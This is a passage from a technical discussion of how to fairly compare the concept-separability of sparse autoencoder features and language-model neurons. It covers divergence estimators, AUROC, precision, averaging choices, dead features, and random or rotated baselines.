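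The average evidence for sports is 0.72 bits for B and infinite for A. With A, 4% of sports articles give a positive activation, which never occurs outside sports and is therefore infinite evidence. The other 96% give an activation of zero, which is very slight evidence against sports (−0.06 bits).

The order of the two distributions also matters. KL(Q‖P), which averages the evidence against sports over the other articles, is 0.72 bits for B but only 0.06 for A. This reverses the ranking under KL(P‖Q), which is infinite for A and finite for B.

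In practice, programs often avoid infinite values by replacing a probability of zero with a tiny constant. For A, that constant decides the result:

| Smallest probability allowed | KL divergence of A | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.55 bits | B |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.35 bits | A |

The two units tie at a floor of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Lowering the floor by each further factor of ten adds 0.13 bits to A's score, because 4% of sports articles have an activation that never occurs elsewhere, and the evidence from each of them increases by 3.3 bits.

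B's estimate also needs a floor. Its few largest activations are nearly all from sports articles, so in a histogram with 160 bins, some of the highest bins contain only sports articles. But those bins hold only about 0.2% of the sports articles, so lowering the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises B's score by about 0.03 bits, compared with 0.80 for A.

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, show that the plug-in estimate has infinite bias, because there is always some chance that a bin contains values from P and none from Q. They also prove that no estimator works reliably for all pairs of distributions. In their example, two versions of Q are too similar to distinguish from samples, yet KL(P‖Q) differs between them by an arbitrarily large amount.

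For example, suppose unit A's true firing rate outside sports is one in a million articles. A sample of 90,000 such articles would have a 91% chance of containing no firings, so it would usually look the same as a sample from a unit that fires on one in a trillion. The true KL divergences of these two units are 0.55 and 1.35 bits, the first below unit B's and the second above it.

Bu and colleagues suggest adding a constant c to each of Q's counts before computing the frequencies. With c = 1 and two bins, one for zeros and one for firings, A scores 0.42 bits. If the firings are spread evenly over 64 bins, it scores 0.18 bits, because Q's 64 empty bins each get a count of 1. Ten times as many articles would raise either figure by about 0.13 bits. The method has a guarantee if the ratio of P to Q is bounded and the sample is large compared with the number of bins times that bound. With two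 bins, the version of A with stray firings easily meets this condition, since its ratio is at most 40.

### Why the JSD stays finite

The JSD is itself an average of KL divergences, but it compares each concept's distribution Pᵢ with the average distribution M:

JSD = (1/k) Σ KL(Pᵢ‖M)

Since Pᵢ makes up 1/k of M, an activation can be at most k times as probable under Pᵢ as under M. Each KL divergence is therefore at most log₂ k, so no floor is needed. This bound also makes the JSD much less sensitive to rare events. The stray firings reduce A's KL divergence from infinity to 0.16 bits, but A's separability score, with zeros kept, falls only from 0.10 to 0.09.

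A drawback of the JSD is that it saturates. It is at its maximum whenever the supports of two distributions (the sets of values they can take) don't overlap, however far apart they are. A neuron whose activations lie between 0 and 1 on sports articles and between 2 and 3 on other articles gets the same score as one whose activations lie between 0 and 1 on sports articles and between 200 and 300 on others.

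Jang, Won and colleagues (2025), in *On the Information Processing of One-Dimensional Wasserstein Distances with Finite Samples*, demonstrate this with simulated sequences of nerve impulses. As they shifted one sequence in time relative to another, the JSD rose steeply for shifts of less than one time unit and then stayed flat. They also trained a small neural network to estimate the shift from ten numbers describing each pair of sequences. The network explained 70% of the variance when these numbers were the contributions of ten bins to the JSD, and 99% when they were Wasserstein distances between corresponding tenths of the samples.

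Saturation is mostly harmless for interpreting units, because if a reader can identify the topic from the activation, a wider gap makes it no clearer. The size of the gap matters more for questions about the model's computation, because later layers respond to the activation's actual value. Saturation is also rare among features when zeros are included in the distributions. The divergence between two groups can reach its maximum only if the feature fires on every text in at least one of them, since otherwise both groups contain zeros and so overlap.

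The JSD also does not depend on the scale of the activations. It belongs to a family called f-divergences, as do the KL divergence and several others. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues (2019), in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*, define them as

D_f(Q‖P) = ∫ f(q(z)/p(z)) p(z) dz

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Doubling all activations halves both densities, so their ratio at corresponding points stays the same. The same is true of any transformation that can be undone, such as taking the logarithm of the positive values. A feature and a neuron can thus have very different scales without affecting the comparison of their true scores. Estimates lose this property if the program uses a fixed bandwidth for all units.

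The family also includes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of activations. It is 0.04 for A and 0.38 for B, so this bounded measure again ranks B higher.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution must move, on average, to turn it into the other. In one dimension, with F and G as the cumulative distribution functions, it equals the area between them:

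W₁ = ∫ |F(u) − G(u)| du

To compute the 1-Wasserstein distance between two samples of equal size, we sort both, pair their values in order, and average the absolute differences. This requires no bins, kernels or floor. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) point out in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that the distance is defined whether or not the distributions have densities. A spike at zero therefore causes no difficulty.

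If the two distribution functions never cross, the area between them is the difference between the unit's mean activations on the two groups of texts. That is the case for all five units in the table. A's mean activation is 0.4 on sports articles (4% of 10) and 0 on the rest, so its distance is 0.4. B's distance is 1.

These distances have the same units as the activations, and the scale of an SAE feature is partly arbitrary. In the basic SAE, we can double a feature's activations by doubling its row of W₁ and its entry in b₁, and keep the reconstruction unchanged by halving its column of W₂. Training procedures usually fix the scale by convention, such as by giving every column of W₂ the same length. A different convention could triple A's activations and raise its distance to 1.2, above B's, without changing what we can infer about a text from A.

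Dividing by the unit's standard deviation over all texts removes this problem. The standard deviation is 1.01 for A and 1.09 for B, so their scores are 0.39 and 0.92.

However, standardising also makes the score depend on how often a feature fires. When a feature is usually zero, its standard deviation is roughly its typical positive value times the square root of its firing rate r̄. If it fires on only one of four equally common topics, its standardised distance is therefore about 4√r̄. That distance is 0.4 at a firing rate of 1% and 0.15 at 0.14%, the average rate of the 65k SAE with an L0 of 93. The largest possible difference in means is 2.31 standard deviations, which occurs when a unit has one fixed value on sports articles and another on everything else. A low firing rate therefore limits a feature's standardised distance, much as it limits its separability score.

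Standardisation makes a unit's firings look larger the rarer they are. A's typical firing is almost 10 standard deviations above its mean. If A fired on one text in 10,000, a typical firing would be about 100 standard deviations above the mean, even though the activation itself would be no larger.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the positive activations instead would give A a score of 0.2, and dividing by their mean would give 0.04. Neither choice has a natural counterpart for B.

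### Sampling error of the Wasserstein distance

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the Wasserstein distance also has a noise floor above zero. With 30,000 sports articles and 90,000 others, the standardised distance averages about 0.009 for a Gaussian neuron unrelated to the topics. The average is lower, about 0.006, for an unrelated feature that fires on 1% of articles, because the zeros in the two samples match perfectly.

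The random error of the estimates is also similar for the two kinds of unit. Across samples of articles, the standard deviation is about 0.006 for A's score and about 0.005 for B's, which is 1.5% of A's score and 0.6% of B's.

Dropping the zeros makes the floors unequal again. If the feature's positive activations are Gaussian and we divide by their standard deviation, its 1,200 active samples give a Wasserstein floor of 0.086, ten times the neuron's. The separability score from a 64-bin histogram had floors of 0.24 and 0.024, also a tenfold difference. Switching to the Wasserstein distance therefore lowers both floors but does not remove the disadvantage of fewer samples.

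Ramdas and colleagues show that when two samples come from the same distribution, the random spread of the Wasserstein distance between them depends on that distribution, which researchers do not know. A significance threshold worked out for a neuron would therefore be wrong for a feature. They use ROC curves to construct a version of the Wasserstein test that avoids this dependence, but their analysis assumes distributions with positive densities, and a zero-inflated feature has no density at zero.

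### AUROC

Suppose we flag every text whose activation exceeds some threshold. As the threshold falls, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of sports articles flagged against the share of other articles flagged. The area under this curve is the AUROC. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes it as the probability that a randomly drawn sports article has a higher activation than a randomly drawn other article, with ties decided at random. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a unit that is no better than chance.

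For A, the sports article has the higher activation in 4% of pairs and both activations are zero in the other 96%, so the AUROC is 0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52. For B, the AUROC is 0.76.

A's curve shows why. It rises straight up to 4%, where the threshold flags every firing with no false positives. The remaining texts all have the same activation, so no threshold can separate them. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes the usual practice of joining such points with a straight line, which here runs from 4% to the top right corner. Most of the area under the curve comes from this line, which represents guessing.

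A feature that fires on a share r of the target texts cannot have an AUROC above (1 + r)/2. AUROC measures how well a unit orders all texts, including the many on which a sparse feature does not fire.

The AUROC does have two advantages for comparing features with neurons. It depends only on the order of the activations, so rescaling them or applying any other strictly increasing transformation doesn't change it. It also lacks the JSD's upward bias. For a unit unrelated to the topics, the average AUROC is exactly 0.5 whether the unit is sparse or dense.

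But AUROC can miss dense units that respond in other ways. Suppose a neuron's activations are near 0 on sports articles, near 5 on half of the other articles, and near −5 on the rest. The activation identifies sports almost perfectly, and the JSD between the two groups is close to its maximum, but the AUROC is 0.5. A neuron with lower activations on sports articles gets an AUROC below 0.5. For example, reversing the sign of B changes its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.24.

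This matters if researchers count only AUROC values above 0.5 as detection. Fereidouni and colleagues tested AURA, an existing concept-removal method that selects units with an AUROC above 0.5 for a concept and weakens their output by an amount that depends on the AUROC. AURA would select A, B and about half of all units unrelated to the concept, but not the reversed B. Using the distance from 0.5 in either direction would treat B and its reversal alike, but unrelated units would then score above chance on average.

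### Precision

Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the target class. Measuring it is similar to interpreting a feature by reading its top examples, since both involve examining the texts that activate a unit most strongly.

If we flag the 1% of articles with A's highest activations, we get exactly the 1,200 on which A fires, and all are about sports. Of the 1,200 articles with B's highest activations, roughly 995 are about sports, a precision of 0.83. This precision does not depend on how well the units separate the other 99% of articles, on which B is more informative.

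The cut-off of 1% happens to match A's firing rate. If we flag more articles, we have to choose some of A's zeros at random, and only 24% of these are about sports:

| Share of articles flagged | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.64 |

A fixed cut-off therefore penalises any feature that fires less often than the cut-off. A feature that fires on 0.14% of articles, all of them about sports, has a precision of 0.35 when we flag 1%. Flagging every text on which a feature fires would avoid this, but a feature that fires only once would then have a precision of 1 for that text's topic. This rule would also flag every text for a neuron like 593, which is always positive.

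*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several such measures on units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The measures gave different estimates of how selective the units were for objects. Precision and a measure based on the difference between class means both gave misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many other images, or both. The paper concludes that the network has no object detectors in its hidden layers and recommends measures from signal detection theory, which take both kinds of error into account.

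By that standard, A is a poor detector, because it misses 96% of sports articles. But if a feature represents something narrower, such as cricket, a low AUROC for "sports" mainly shows that the label is too broad. Precision better tests whether a unit's firings have a single meaning, while AUROC better tests whether the unit can stand in for the label.

### Wasserstein neurons

Filus and Pokuciński consider the main limitation of the JSD-based score to be that it needs concept labels, and the four measures above share this limitation. The Wasserstein distance can also be used without labels, to compare a neuron's activations with a Gaussian curve.

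Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, studied neurons in the MLP layers of several language models. They took each neuron's values before any nonlinear function, standardized them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that only the distribution's shape mattered, and computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian. Most neurons were close to Gaussian. In Llama-2-7B, for example, a randomly chosen neuron had a distance of 0.050. A small group had much higher distances, including one at 0.524, and they named these "Wasserstein neurons".

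They interpret a large distance as a sign of entanglement, meaning that a neuron has to give very different outputs for similar inputs. To measure this directly, they took pairs of inputs and divided the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs, after normalising both. The average of this ratio, which they call mapping difficulty, correlated highly with the distance from a Gaussian.

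Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, checked this relation in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They listed the top 1% of neurons on each measure, then calculated the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.67 to 0.83 between distance and mapping difficulty, 0.24 to 0.53 between distance and skewness (a measure of asymmetry), and 0.08 to 0.28 between distance and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). The distance therefore measures more than asymmetry or heavy tails.

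These neurons also affect how well the models perform. When Kong and colleagues set the negative values of the top 1% in each layer to zero, Llama's accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair fell from 84% to 55% on one test, where chance is 50%. Doing the same to the 40% of neurons closest to Gaussian harmed the model's general predictions about as much, but its accuracy on the test was 86%. Precision and other measures that look only at a neuron's highest activations can therefore miss important information, which in this case was in the negative values.

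On the same test, a large distance would not show that an SAE feature is entangled, because sparsity alone makes the distance large. Suppose a feature fires with probability r and always has the same positive value when it does. After standardisation, its zeros lie at −√(r/(1 − r)) and its firings at √((1 − r)/r). As r shrinks, the zeros approach 0 and make up almost the whole distribution. The firings move further out, but their contribution to the average distance is only about r × 1/√r = √r, which also goes to zero.

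The feature's distance from a Gaussian therefore approaches the distance from a single point at 0. Since every value of the Gaussian has to move to that point, this is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable Z:

E|Z| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

The limit is the same if the positive activations vary in size, because their average contribution after standardisation is never more than about √r. At realistic firing rates, the distance is already close to it:

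| Firing rate | Distance from a Gaussian |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.85 |
| 0.01% | 0.81 |
| limit as the rate goes to 0 | 0.80 |

All of these are well above the 0.524 for Sawmya and colleagues' entangled neuron. A feature that fired on 1% of texts at random would get the same 0.85 as one that fired only on Arabic script. Unit B responds to sports, but its distance is about 0.01.

Sawmya and colleagues applied the measure only to the dense outputs of linear maps, where a Gaussian is a sensible baseline. The closest equivalent in an SAE would be a feature's values before ReLU or the threshold sets most of them to zero. It is an open question whether a large distance would also indicate entanglement there.

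## Which units should be counted, and against which dense baseline?

The measures described so far score one unit at a time. To compare an SAE with a model's neurons, researchers must combine thousands of scores into one, which means deciding which units to include and how much weight to give each. These choices can change the result severalfold for SAE features, but they hardly matter for residual-stream neurons, which are all active on every text.

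### Ways to average

An imaginary SAE has 16,384 features and is applied to 120,000 texts in four equal classes. Of these features, 20% never fire on the texts, 30% fire on 12 texts each, 40% on 600 and 10% on 6,000. These rates give an L0 of 115, close to that of one of the published SAEs.

The table shows the average score in two opposite cases. In the first, no feature is related to the topics, and the scores come from a 64-bin histogram that excludes zero activations. In the second, each feature that fires does so on only one topic, and the scores are calculated exactly, with zero activations included.

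| Features included | Unrelated to topics, zeros dropped | Perfectly selective, zeros kept |
|---|---|---|
| All, scoring 1 if they never fire | 0.64 | – |
| All, scoring 0 if they never fire | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Those that fire at least once | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Those that fire on at least 0.1% of texts | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Those that fire on at least 1% of texts | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| All, weighted by number of firings | 0.18 | 0.18 |

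In the first case, the features with 12 firings score about 0.96 each from noise alone. They account for less than half a percent of all firings but almost two thirds of the 0.44. In the second case, the same features pull the average down, because they can score at most 0.01. An unrelated neuron would score 0.024 whichever row we used.

A program that applies the single-concept rule mechanically could produce the first row, because a feature that never fires has no activations outside a single concept.

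A minimum firing rate removes most of the noise, but it also removes the features that make an SAE useful. A high cut-off leaves the features most like neurons. A cut-off of 1% would exclude Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, and the 10% cut-off that Fereidouni and colleagues used for concept removal would exclude unit A.

An average weighted by activity describes what someone sees when they explain a single text through its hundred or so active features, because they meet frequent features far more often than rare ones. The unweighted average is a better description for someone who browses the whole SAE feature by feature and so meets each one equally often. The drawback of weighting is that a feature that fires on every text counts as much as 140 features with the average firing rate of 0.7%.

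### Features that never fire

A feature that never fires on any input is called dead. The share of dead features varies widely between models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports that identical settings produced almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

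They trace the difference to constant offsets in the activations. Before its threshold, a feature with weights w computes w·x, which splits into two parts:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input. If μ is large, a feature whose weights point away from it is always negative and never fires, while one whose weights point towards it fires on everything. Simon and colleagues measure the offset by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. At the start of training, the share of features that no input can push above zero is about

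Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, for which the formula gives practically no dead features. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, which gives 39%, and the competition between features in a TopK SAE silences many more. Subtracting μ from the activations before training cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

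Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead features for every language model they examined. Most features that never fire on a labelled dataset are therefore probably alive but fire rarely. A feature with a firing rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 20% chance of never firing on the 16,000 training messages of Emotions, and an 82% chance on the 2,000 test messages. So the set of features that ever fire depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the SAE.

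### Sparser SAEs and mixed features

The average also depends on which SAE is used to represent features. Fereidouni and colleagues found higher scores at lower L0, but a sparser SAE does not necessarily have cleaner features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered these features, but one with an L0 of 5 blended features that tended to occur together. The blended features reconstructed the data with a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features at the same L0.

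With coarse labels, such blending could raise a feature's separability score. A feature that mixes "stadium" with "league table" fires on more sports articles than a feature for either one alone, so with zeros kept it could score higher even though it is less monosemantic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

### Overlap expected by chance

Width also complicates comparisons of top-80 lists. If the lists were random, a Gemma neuron on one concept's list would have a 3.5% chance (80/2,304) of being on another's, and a feature would have a 0.12% chance (80/65,536). Two random lists would share 2.8 neurons on average but only 0.1 features.

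Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, addressed the same problem for lists of input variables chosen by a statistical procedure. Her index is based on the size of the intersection, with a correction for chance. If two lists of k items, drawn from n, have r in common, we subtract the expected overlap k²/n and divide by the largest possible excess:

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Correcting for chance makes little difference here. Two lists that share 40 of their 80 units have a corrected overlap of 0.48 for neurons and 0.50 for the 65,536 features. The correction is even smaller for the published overlaps, which count only units on every concept's list. By chance, 0.003 neurons would be on all four parts-of-speech lists, but 36 to 57 are.

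Shuffling the labels, so that no unit has any relation to the concepts, gives a more informative comparison than random lists. Each concept's texts are then a random sample of the whole collection, so each unit's mean activation is nearly the same for every concept and the lists are almost identical. The overlap is therefore close to 100%, rather than the 3.5% for random lists. The published overlaps lie between these two extremes and depend heavily on constant offsets. For example, if 50 neurons have offsets large enough to put them on all four lists, the overlap is at least 50/(50 + 4 × 30), or 29%, regardless of the other neurons' activations.

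Features can have large offsets as well. Feature 15298 of the 16k SAE, which Fereidouni and colleagues plot for AG News, takes values between about 400 and 560 on all four topics. Ranking by mean activation also excludes neurons with mostly negative values. Neuron 574, plotted for parts of speech, runs from about −35 to 5, so it could never reach the top 80 however well it separated nouns from verbs. Subtracting each unit's overall mean before ranking would remove the offsets, and ranking by the absolute difference would allow mostly negative neurons to be selected.

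### The best of many units

Researchers often look for the single unit that best detects a concept. A wider representation has an advantage in this search even if none of its units is related to the concept. If m independent scores are normally distributed noise, the largest lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. This formula gives 3.9 for 2,304 units and 4.7 for 65,536. More exact values are 3.5 and 4.3, but the difference is still about 0.8.

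For example, with 100 sports articles and 100 others, the AUROC of an unrelated dense unit averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 2,304 such units would reach about 0.64, and the best of 65,536 about 0.67. Features that rarely fire gain less AUROC by chance, because most pairs of articles are tied, but they gain more on precision and under the single-concept rule. If 5,000 unrelated features fire five times each, about 20 of them will fire on only one of four topics.

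We remove this advantage by choosing the best unit on one half of the texts and scoring it on the other half, where an unrelated unit's AUROC again averages 0.5.

A wide representation has a second advantage that testing on separate data cannot remove. Any direction in activation space, even a random one, has some real correlation with each concept, and among tens of thousands of directions, a few will correlate fairly strongly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the number of features alone can inflate the results of tests that pick the best feature. Running the same search on an equally wide set of random units measures this effect. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes a similar control for experiments that alter single features, comparing the effect of each chosen feature with the effects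 of randomly selected ones.

### What residual-stream coordinates represent

The neurons in the published comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, and no nonlinear function acts on them individually. One can test whether these coordinates differ from arbitrary directions by treating the entries of one activation vector as a sample. If concepts lie in random directions, the entries should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues found much higher values in a trained model, but almost exactly 3 after randomly rotating the activations.

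Later work supports their suspicion that the training algorithm, Adam, is responsible. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so training depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares identical models with 12 million parameters, trained either with Adam or with plain gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed close to the Gaussian value with gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* reports that modifying both the optimiser and the attention mechanism reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Some coordinates are therefore special, but as a side effect of training, which is no reason to expect them to represent concepts.

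A random rotation is a useful baseline. If rotated coordinates score as high as the original ones, the published gap between features and neurons is a gap between features and arbitrary directions in general. The activations should be centred first, because a rotation spreads an offset across the coordinates without removing it. An offset of 1,000 in one of 2,304 coordinates becomes about 21 in a typical rotated coordinate.

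A layer's average separability score can also rise when a rotation makes the layer less interpretable. Suppose a layer has one ideal sports neuron, whose mean activation is five standard deviations higher for sports, and 2,303 neurons that carry no information about topics. All have independent Gaussian noise of the same size. The sports neuron scores about 0.6, so the layer's average is about 0.0003. After a random rotation, every coordinate's mean shifts slightly for sports, by 0.08 standard deviations on average. The layer's average score rises about 80-fold, to about 0.02, although the rotation destroyed the only interpretable neuron. For small shifts, a unit's score is proportional to the size of its shift, while a rotation preserves the sum of the squared shifts, so the average is highest when the information is spread evenly. A high average for neurons can therefore reflect entanglement,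 which researchers hope to avoid.

### MLP neurons and other dense baselines

MLP neurons are a harder baseline to beat. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. To measure how much this matters, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs when every other unit was fixed at its average value. They tried this with MLP neurons and with the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which are a linear function of the neurons and so contain no information that the neurons lack.

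The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. Most of the apparent advantage of SAE features in earlier work came from using the outputs as the baseline. The rest disappeared when Arora and colleagues used a better method to estimate each unit's effect, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. This test measured causal effects, not activation distributions, so it does not imply that MLP neurons would match features on separability. Still, it shows that a lead over residual-stream coordinates may not extend to MLP neurons.

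A comparison with MLP neurons should use an SAE trained on the same MLP layer. Otherwise the features and neurons are computed from different information, and any gap between their activation distributions may come from the difference in layers.

Arora and colleagues also describe the two signs of a neuron separately. One MLP neuron in layer 23, when negative, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. In most of their examples, scaling its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. To treat the signs as separate units, we replace each neuron x with max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so a neuron that represents one concept when positive and another when negative becomes two units with one concept each. This doubles the number of units and gives each of them exact zeros, as features have. The split lowers a dense neuron's score only a little: Unit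 B's score of 0.25 becomes 0.24 for its positive half and 0.20 for its negative half.

Principal components are a fourth possible baseline. They are the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary most, so they are fitted to the data, as SAE features are, but without sparsity. An unweighted average of their separability scores would give the last component, which may have almost no variance, as much weight as the first.

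| Baseline | What a higher score for SAE features would show |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | Features beat directions with no clear claim to meaning |
| Random rotation of these | Features beat arbitrary dense directions |
| Principal components | Features beat directions fitted to the data without sparsity |
| MLP neurons, same layer | Features beat the units the model itself treats separately |
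| MLP neurons, split by sign | The lead is not due to neurons having two signs |
| SAE with random encoder, same width and L0 | The lead is due to learned directions, not to sparsity or width |

All but the last of these baselines differ from the SAE in sparsity, and most differ in width too.

### SAEs with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues posted a study asking whether trained SAEs beat SAEs that have partly random weights. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which assigns each feature a direction and uses it to rebuild the activation vector. They made three baselines:

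- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual
- a soft-frozen decoder, with directions that start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
- a frozen encoder, with random weights, so that only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn

The first test used artificial data to check whether SAEs find known features. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. The BatchTopK SAE, which picks the largest activations across a batch of inputs, matched 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered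 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

They then trained SAEs and baselines on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. For each baseline, the table uses the method of drawing random weights that they chose for their main results.

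| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best feature | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a news topic or a programming language, from the one or five features that differ most between texts with and without the concept. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Causal editing replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city.

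In a test of interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each of 200 features from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test, and their headline figures use the frozen decoder for probing but the soft-frozen decoder for editing. In 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a baseline, across two SAE designs and three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in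 all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-feature probing and in 20 on causal editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

Some ties are mainly due to an insensitive test rather than similar SAEs. In layer 19, causal editing scores ranged only from 0.491 to 0.512, but in probing the best baseline trailed the trained SAE by about 0.05 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for JumpReLU.

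The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept's direction. But a vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 limit still allows a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, probing accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

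The frozen-encoder SAE is the relevant baseline for comparing activation distributions, because a separability score depends only on when and how strongly features fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn features that respond to sports. With a frozen encoder, each feature has a learned threshold but a random direction that training doesn't change, so it is as sparse as a trained feature but hasn't learned to detect anything in particular. In the table, probing with the best feature of this baseline keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. No one appears to have published a separability score for this baseline. If the score were close to the trained 16k SAE's 0.650 on AG News, at the same width and L0, most of the gap between features and neurons would be due to sparsity and the estimator.

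The random-dictionary approach has spread to other measurements. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* tests whether SAEs trained from different random starting points learn the same directions. With limited training, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the decoders' similarity was within 1.5% of the value for random decoders.

### SAEs trained on random models

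One can randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and judge from the descriptions which tokens activated them. In the larger models, the scores for these judgements were similar whether the weights were trained or random. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

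Features from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. A random transformer's activations still contain information about which token it received, and an SAE can recover this.

Such features could do very well on the word-level datasets in the published comparison, since a feature tied to a single word can score 1 even if the model has learned nothing about parts of speech. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline. For separability, this baseline would show how much of the features' score comes from each class's vocabulary and how much from what the model has learned.

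## Which estimators give a fair comparison?

An estimator can favour features or neurons for many reasons, and papers rarely report every setting that matters. But one can test an estimator without knowing its settings by running it on units whose correct scores are known.

### Four requirements

A fair estimator should meet four requirements, each of which has a simple test.

- A unit unrelated to the concepts should score zero on average, whether it is sparse or dense. To test this, shuffle the labels and recompute every score.
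- Rescaling a unit should not change its score. To test this, multiply its activations by ten.
- The estimator should measure the same quantity for both kinds of unit. To test this, simulate a sparse unit and a dense one with the same true JSD. For example, unit A, which fires on 4% of sports articles and nothing else, carries 0.020 bits about an article's topic. So does a Gaussian neuron whose mean is 0.39 standard deviations higher for sports, so the two should get the same score.
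- Sparsity alone should earn nothing. To test this, make a neuron sparse without adding any information, and check that its score does not rise.

The first and third requirements resemble two properties that *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) defines for measures of dependence. If two variables are independent, the average estimate should be zero at every sample size. If two pairs of variables are equally dependent, their average estimates should be equal even if one pair has more data. Common measures lack both properties. The maximal information coefficient, which detects nonlinear relationships, should be 0 for independent variables, but in 10,000 simulations it averaged 0.36 with 20 data points and 0.25 with 80.

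### The thresholded-neuron test

The test for the fourth requirement relies on the data-processing inequality. If we compute Z from X alone, Z cannot carry more information about a third variable than X does. A unit's JSD is the mutual information between its activation and the concept, so no operation on the activation can raise it. DeDeo and colleagues point out that this includes merging several values into one.

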